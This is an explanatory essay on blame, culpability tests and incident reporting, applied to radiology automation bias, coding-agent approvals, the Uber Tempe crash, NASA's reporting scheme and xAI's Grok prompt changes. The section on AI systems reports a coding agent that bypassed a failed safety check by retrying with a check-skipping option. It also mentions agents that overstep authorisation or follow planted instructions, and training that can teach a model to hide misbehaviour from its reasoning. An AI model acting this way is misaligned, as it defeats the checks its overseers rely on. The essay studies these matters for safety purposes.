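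Taib and colleagues do not break down their results by experience, but three other experiments do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with advice from a supposed AI system that was wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases. In a more recent study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan gave six radiologists 200 mammograms and shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues showed nine radiologists brain scans on which an AI tool had marked aneurysms that were not there.

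| Share who went wrong after wrong advice | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: gave a wrong rating | 80% | 75% | 55% |
| Pesapane's team, in AuntMinnieEurope: followed the AI | 42% | 37% | 30% |
| Kim and colleagues: did not firmly rule out the false aneurysm | 77% | 53% | 37% |
| The same readers without AI | 37% | 40% | 37% |

A radiologist who gave a wrong rating passes the substitution test at every level of experience on the figures from Dratsch and colleagues. On Pesapane's figures, radiologists at every level fail if the investigator asks what a colleague *would* have done, but they pass Reason's peer question, because no honest radiologist could be sure of avoiding an error that colleagues make about a third of the time. A hospital should choose its wording before an incident, because the wording can decide the case.

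The results from Kim and colleagues show why the substitute must have comparable experience. A novice who took the false aneurysm seriously while using the tool acted as most novices did, although few did so without it. The tool made no overall difference to the specialists, so a specialist who made the same error would have a weaker excuse. Failing to firmly rule out an aneurysm is a mild error, though, and some readers had reasons for caution. Two radiologists said that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted because of possible legal consequences, so fear of blame can lead to unnecessary tests.

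Experience doesn't always help that much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on teaching decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label, the tutors were wrong in 66% of cases and the lay people in 75.5%, so a tutor who made this error would also pass the substitution test. Professionals can also recognize the right answer and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who had classified a scan correctly still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. A trainee who did this would fail the test as strictly worded, because trainees kept their plan in about four in five cases.

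None of these percentages transfers directly to a real incident. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point about the study by Dratsch and colleagues, which used a simulated AI system. A tool in daily use would be wrong far less than 30% of the time, so readers might trust it more. Pesapane's team studied only two radiologists at each level. Averages also hide differences between easy and hard scans. A hospital could get better evidence by putting the scan from the incident, with the AI's original output, into the ordinary worklists of several colleagues. They would not know the outcome, so hindsight would not affect their judgment as it can with Reason's jury of peers.

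Pesapane's team also found that errors depended on how the software presented its advice. Radiologists followed 36% of its wrong advice when it showed only a rating, and 18% when it added a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the rating. The heatmap round came last, so practice may explain part of the drop. Still, if a hospital bought software without heatmaps, some of the responsibility for a radiologist's error may lie with the people who chose it.

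### Programmers who click "approve"

Coding agents are AI systems that write and run code, and many ask the programmer's permission before they run a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's own agent approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they think about plans but approve commands with little thought.

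Anthropic also measured the error directly in a coding study for which it hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

A programmer who approves a destructive command therefore passes the substitution test easily, especially late in a long session. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing approval requests with an automated check. But even if programmers at work were three times as alert, most would still approve the command.

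Switching off permission requests is a more deliberate choice. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's agent start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. New users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and the share rises with experience. If the employer forbids switching off the requests, a programmer who does so knowingly violates a procedure, and Reason's tree leads to "possible reckless violation" unless the procedure was unworkable. A rule that requires someone to read hundreds of requests a day carefully is arguably unworkable.

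In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default, so for many commands no person now makes a decision. In those cases the act to judge is the choice of setting, which an administrator may have made. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who ignored this advice and lost a database would look careless, but the study gives little reason to think they would have caught the command by clicking through requests.

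### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across the road at night. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the backup driver. She was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Houck writes in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* that the car had detected Herzberg but neither stopped nor alerted Vasquez.

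In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the US accident board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes with watching a machine that nearly always works. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had banned phone use at the wheel but rarely checked whether operators obeyed.

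On Reason's tree, the investigator first asks about intention. Vasquez presumably meant to look at the phone, but nobody suggests that she meant to hurt anyone. The case against her concerned distraction, so the questions about drugs and illness don't apply. The investigator then asks about knowing violations. Uber's phone ban was clear, correct and easy to follow, so the investigator reaches the verdict "possible reckless violation" without asking what another operator would have done.

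The verdict changes if the investigator describes the unsafe act as a failure to watch the road. The procedure the driver broke is then the one that required her to sit alone in a self-driving car and stay alert for a rare failure. If Htin is right that people cannot keep this up, the procedure was unworkable and the verdict is "system-induced violation". When Dekker says that people draw the line, he has in mind choices like how to describe the act.

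The substitution test could give yet another answer. A comparable operator would quite possibly have let their attention drift, since the board considered complacency typical, but it is much less certain that they would have watched a video. Uber had cameras inside its cars, so an investigator could have counted how often other operators looked at their phones. If most did, Vasquez would pass. The NHS's *Being fair tool* starts with this test, and a pass would normally clear her before anyone considered the ban on phones, so the order of the questions could decide her case.

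Reason wanted investigators to apply the tree to each unsafe act, so they should also apply it to Uber's managers. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The managers presumably intended the cut but not the harm. They probably didn't violate a safety procedure, since Fortune reports that the unit had no formal safety plan. The branch that applies to Vasquez therefore doesn't apply to them, and the next step is the substitution test. They may well fail it, because competitors such as Cruise used two operators. If they had adequate training and experience, the result is "possible negligent error", which is milder than hers because the tree treats breaking a safety rule more severely than failing to write one.

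Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The charge, filed in 2020, was negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, so she admitted to a more culpable state of mind than the original charge required. But people accept plea deals for many reasons, so her plea is weak evidence of what she was thinking in the car.

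Dekker's restorative questions would start with Herzberg's family, who needed an explanation as well as compensation. Uber soon reached a settlement with them. Vasquez and the other operators had needs too, including a second person in the car or some other help in staying alert. Uber was obliged to provide this and to fix the software. It told the board that its new version would have braked for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. These questions lead to more repairs than the prosecution did, but they do not settle whether Vasquez should ever supervise a test car again.

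### The AI system itself

Some of the tree's questions also make sense for an AI model. An investigator can check whether a model broke an instruction and whether that instruction was clear. In one case Anthropic describes, an agent's command failed a safety check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Intention is harder to establish. Anthropic distinguishes agents that overstep what the user authorised, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions planted by an attacker or pursue a goal of their own. Only the last resembles sabotage in Reason's tree. The questions about drugs and illness don't apply to a model, and the question about training hardly separates one case from another, since almost everything a model does depends on how its developer trained it.

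The substitution test is easy to run on software, because a developer can give the same task to another system or to people. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. When the check misses a command, most people would have missed it too, so the check passes the test. The developer still has to fix it, so passing makes little practical difference. Franchina raises the possibility that AI could become the benchmark for judging people. By that standard, most of the 910 testers who approved the command would fail, because the software would have stopped it. Johnston's wording rules this out because it requires the substitute to be a comparable person.

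## Incident reporting and blame at AI developers

People have good reasons not to report their own mistakes. A report takes work, it may change nothing, and most people would rather forget the episode. Above all, they worry about what will happen to them or their colleagues. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason looked at two aviation schemes that had overcome this, one at NASA and one at British Airways, and picked out five factors:

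- protection from discipline, as far as practicable
- confidentiality, or the removal of names from reports
- separation of the people who collect and analyse reports from those who can punish
- rapid, useful feedback to the people who report
- ease of making a report

The first three build trust, which a company can easily lose. Reason quotes two people who helped run the schemes, and they warn that disciplining even one person because of a report could stop useful reports.

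British Airways also had a way to handle unreported mistakes. It scanned its flight recorders for unsafe events, and when one was serious, a representative of the pilots' union discussed it with the crew without identifying them to managers. An AI developer could use a similar go-between, since its software probably logs most of the changes its engineers make.

### The NASA scheme

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

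The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to collect safety reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. NASA's analysts delete anything that could identify the reporter and return the strip of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt.

The FAA's current policy, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), says the agency does not ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone, unless they concern a crime or an accident. NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached.

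The FAA may still learn about a violation from another source. It can then make a formal finding against the person, but it waives the fine or suspension if the case meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
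- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

This protection is narrower than "no-fault" suggests. A pilot who deliberately departs from an unworkable procedure gets no waiver, although that would count as a system-induced violation in Reason's tree. However, the FAA can't use the pilot's own report against them, so they usually lose nothing by sending it.

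NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start and over 30,000 in 1995. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. The waiver doesn't explain all of this growth, because drone operators now have their own form and organisations can forward copies from their internal systems. But people clearly trust the scheme enough to use it, and the FAA states that there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

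### Proposals for AI developers

Proposals to apply these ideas to AI tend to treat no-fault reporting, just culture and culpability trees as the same thing. No-fault reporting only limits what an employer or regulator may do with a report. A just culture also requires staff to know which conduct is unacceptable, and a culpability tree is a method for judging a single act. NASA's scheme shows that an industry can have no-fault reporting without a culpability tree.

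An early paper on the subject, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. One of her lessons is that "blame is the enemy of safety", and Dobbe recommends a just culture of the kind Dekker describes. In such a culture, an organisation decides in advance who handles incidents and who chooses those people, keeps the process separate from performance reviews, and allows appeals. Dobbe also recommends reporting systems and advises organisations to find out why staff avoid them. The usual reasons, which match three of Reason's factors, are that the interface is confusing, that nobody follows up on reports, and that staff fear someone will use the information against them or a colleague.

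Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe organisations that investigate failures in order to improve the system and don't treat blame as the main remedy. They point out that large technology companies already do something similar to keep online services running. Engineers at Google and elsewhere write "postmortems" after failures and agree on an error budget, the amount of downtime a service may have. If a service exceeds its budget, the engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a postmortem.

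Kroll and colleagues think this works because executives commit themselves beforehand. They warn that letting staff raise concerns achieves little unless the organisation has already agreed to act on them.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the most direct proposal for no-fault reporting. They want AI incident reporting modelled on NASA's scheme, which they describe as "anonymous, no-fault". But NASA's scheme is confidential, not anonymous. Analysts can phone a reporter with questions before they remove the name, and the identification strip returned to the pilot proves that the pilot reported in time. A fully anonymous scheme for AI would lose both advantages.

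None of these works proposes using Reason's tree or the substitution test. Apparently no one has published a proposal to use either at an AI developer, and no developer seems to have said publicly that it uses either. Some may do so privately in disciplinary cases.

### What developers disclose and promise

The AI Incident Database, inspired by aviation databases, collects news reports of harm involving AI. In 2023 its editors began to tag official responses from the companies involved, hoping these would supply details that journalists lacked. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses all 962 incidents then in the database. The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five met the core definition of a proactive, official acknowledgement by a responsible organisation. None appeared to have come to the database directly from a developer or deployer.

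Most of the others recorded how victims, lawmakers and other people reacted, or quoted comments that companies had given to journalists or regulators. In these comments, the companies often blamed someone else. When a sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The official responses were not much more useful. Microsoft published a blog post about learning from Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, but did not explain what it would do differently.

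This study provides little information about reporting inside companies. A developer could have an excellent internal reporting scheme and tell the public nothing, but then other developers wouldn't learn from its incidents. This happened in aviation before the crash of TWA 514, when another airline's flight nearly hit the same mountain and other airlines didn't learn of it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what companies promise their staff. It scores the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Eight companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly for holding regular safety drills and interviewing engineers about early signs of danger.

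On channels for raising concerns, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 each scored 90%. Microsoft and xAI each scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but contained no commitment against retaliation. Most of the rest scored 10% or lower. The scores apply only to the companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests.

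Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer and promised to protect them from retaliation. The officer also approved training and deployment decisions, so reporting was less separate from decision-making than in aviation, where NASA collects incident reports and the FAA regulates. Reports about the officer could go to the board.

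A bigger limitation is that such channels mainly help people who report that the company or a colleague has broken the rules. An engineer who reports her own mistake needs a promise that her employer won't discipline her for the mistake. A ban on retaliation doesn't clearly give her this, because the company can say it is punishing the mistake and not the report.

The law has much the same gap. Stelling and colleagues explain that in California, large developers must publish their frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate them. In the EU, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. These duties bind the company. Both jurisdictions also have whistleblower rules that cover some people who report dangers or breaches at AI companies, but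 the rules are meant for people who expose wrongdoing, not for people who admit their own errors.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

Twice in 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI blamed an unapproved change for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok. Both changes were to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. A single edit to it can affect every user's answers.

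In February, users noticed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He did not name the employee, but colleagues could probably work out who it was from these details, which NASA's analysts would have deleted.

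On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said someone had "circumvented" the existing review process for prompt changes. The company reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised extra checks on employees who edit the prompt. It also began publishing its prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

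The February employee intended the edit but apparently meant no harm, and nothing public suggests drugs or illness. The next question on Reason's tree is therefore whether the employee knowingly violated a procedure. Babuschkin said the employee asked nobody before making the edit, but he did not say that a rule required asking. xAI had a review process by May, but its statements do not make clear whether it had one in February. If it did, and the employee knew about the process and could reasonably have followed it, the edit falls under "possible reckless violation".

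If there was no such rule, the substitution test comes next, with another newcomer to xAI as the substitute. If this newcomer would probably have made the change without asking, the act passes the test and the employee is blameless. If not, the investigator asks about training. Babuschkin blamed the employee for not having absorbed the company's culture, but on Reason's tree this arguably means that xAI had not trained the employee properly, which would make the act a system-induced error and count against the company.

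The May case looks worse for the employee. "Circumvented" suggests someone knew about the review and avoided it, which again leads to "possible reckless violation". But the verdict depends on circumstances that outsiders can't determine. It would change to "system-induced violation" if the review was unworkable, for example because it took so long that staff had to bypass it to fix urgent problems. If a manager ordered the change, the investigator would have to apply the tree to them too. If the employee wanted Grok to spread a claim they knew to be false, the case would be closer to sabotage.

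xAI also did not say whether the same person was responsible both times. If it was someone else, the case fits Johnston's warning that replacing a person leaves the hazard in place. xAI's explanation in February focused on one employee's background, and three months later someone could still change the prompt without a review. The checks it promised in May at least addressed the missing review.

In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty used in training had accidentally affected a model's written reasoning, which developers read to check for misbehaviour. Such a penalty can teach a model to leave misbehaviour out of its reasoning while still misbehaving. If this was an accident, nobody knowingly broke a procedure, and the investigator goes to the substitution test. Other developers can check their own training for the same fault without knowing the test's result or who made the error,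 much as other airlines could have warned their pilots about the approach to Dulles.

### Shared habits, missing rules and protection for the company

The substitution test works badly if a person's peers have the same risky habits. Barkett and colleagues borrow the term "normalization of deviance" from research on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen erosion in the space shuttle's rocket seals for years, and each safe flight made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies can drift in the same way while everyone follows the rules.

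Hospitals have this problem too, but they can compare their habits with long-established standards, whereas in a new industry common practice becomes the standard. At least one AI company's safety policy took competitors' behaviour into account. The version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones.

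Barkett and colleagues admit that their evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. If they are right about the drift, clearing an engineer who did what everyone in the industry does won't change the habit, but someone outside the team could spot it by reading the incident reports. Kroll and colleagues want developers to have independent critics with access to information and protection from retaliation. They cite experiments in which devil's advocates had little effect when the rest of the group saw the role as a formality. A developer could also invite safety specialists from aviation or nuclear power to join the jury for the substitution test, although they would know less about the work.

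Developers may also have few settled procedures for anyone to violate. Kroll and colleagues note that software teams usually record their decisions informally, if at all. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most frameworks, even for actions as important as pausing development. California's fines could encourage this vagueness, since companies that make fewer commitments have fewer they can be fined for breaking. If no rule forbids a grave risk, the worst classification on Reason's tree for a sober employee who takes it without meaning harm is "possible negligent error".

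Marx's test is better here because it doesn't depend on a rule. Suppose an engineer switches off a safety monitor to finish a job sooner, knowing what it guards against. Marx would call this reckless if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, whatever the company's policy said. But the investigator has to establish what the engineer knew.

Companies might also use protections meant for their staff to protect themselves. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies report incidents and near misses to governments, and to other developers that do the same. If such a scheme copied NASA's waiver unchanged, the company would receive the immunity.

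The waiver in aviation is much more limited. It covers the individual who reports, excludes accidents, and lets the FAA investigate anything it learns from other sources. Kroll and colleagues say that reporting should be "safe for the individual and consequential for the organization". To make it consequential for the organization, Barkett and colleagues suggest an independent investigator like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings in full. An xAI engineer could then report in confidence that someone had bypassed a review, and the company would still have to explain why that was possible.
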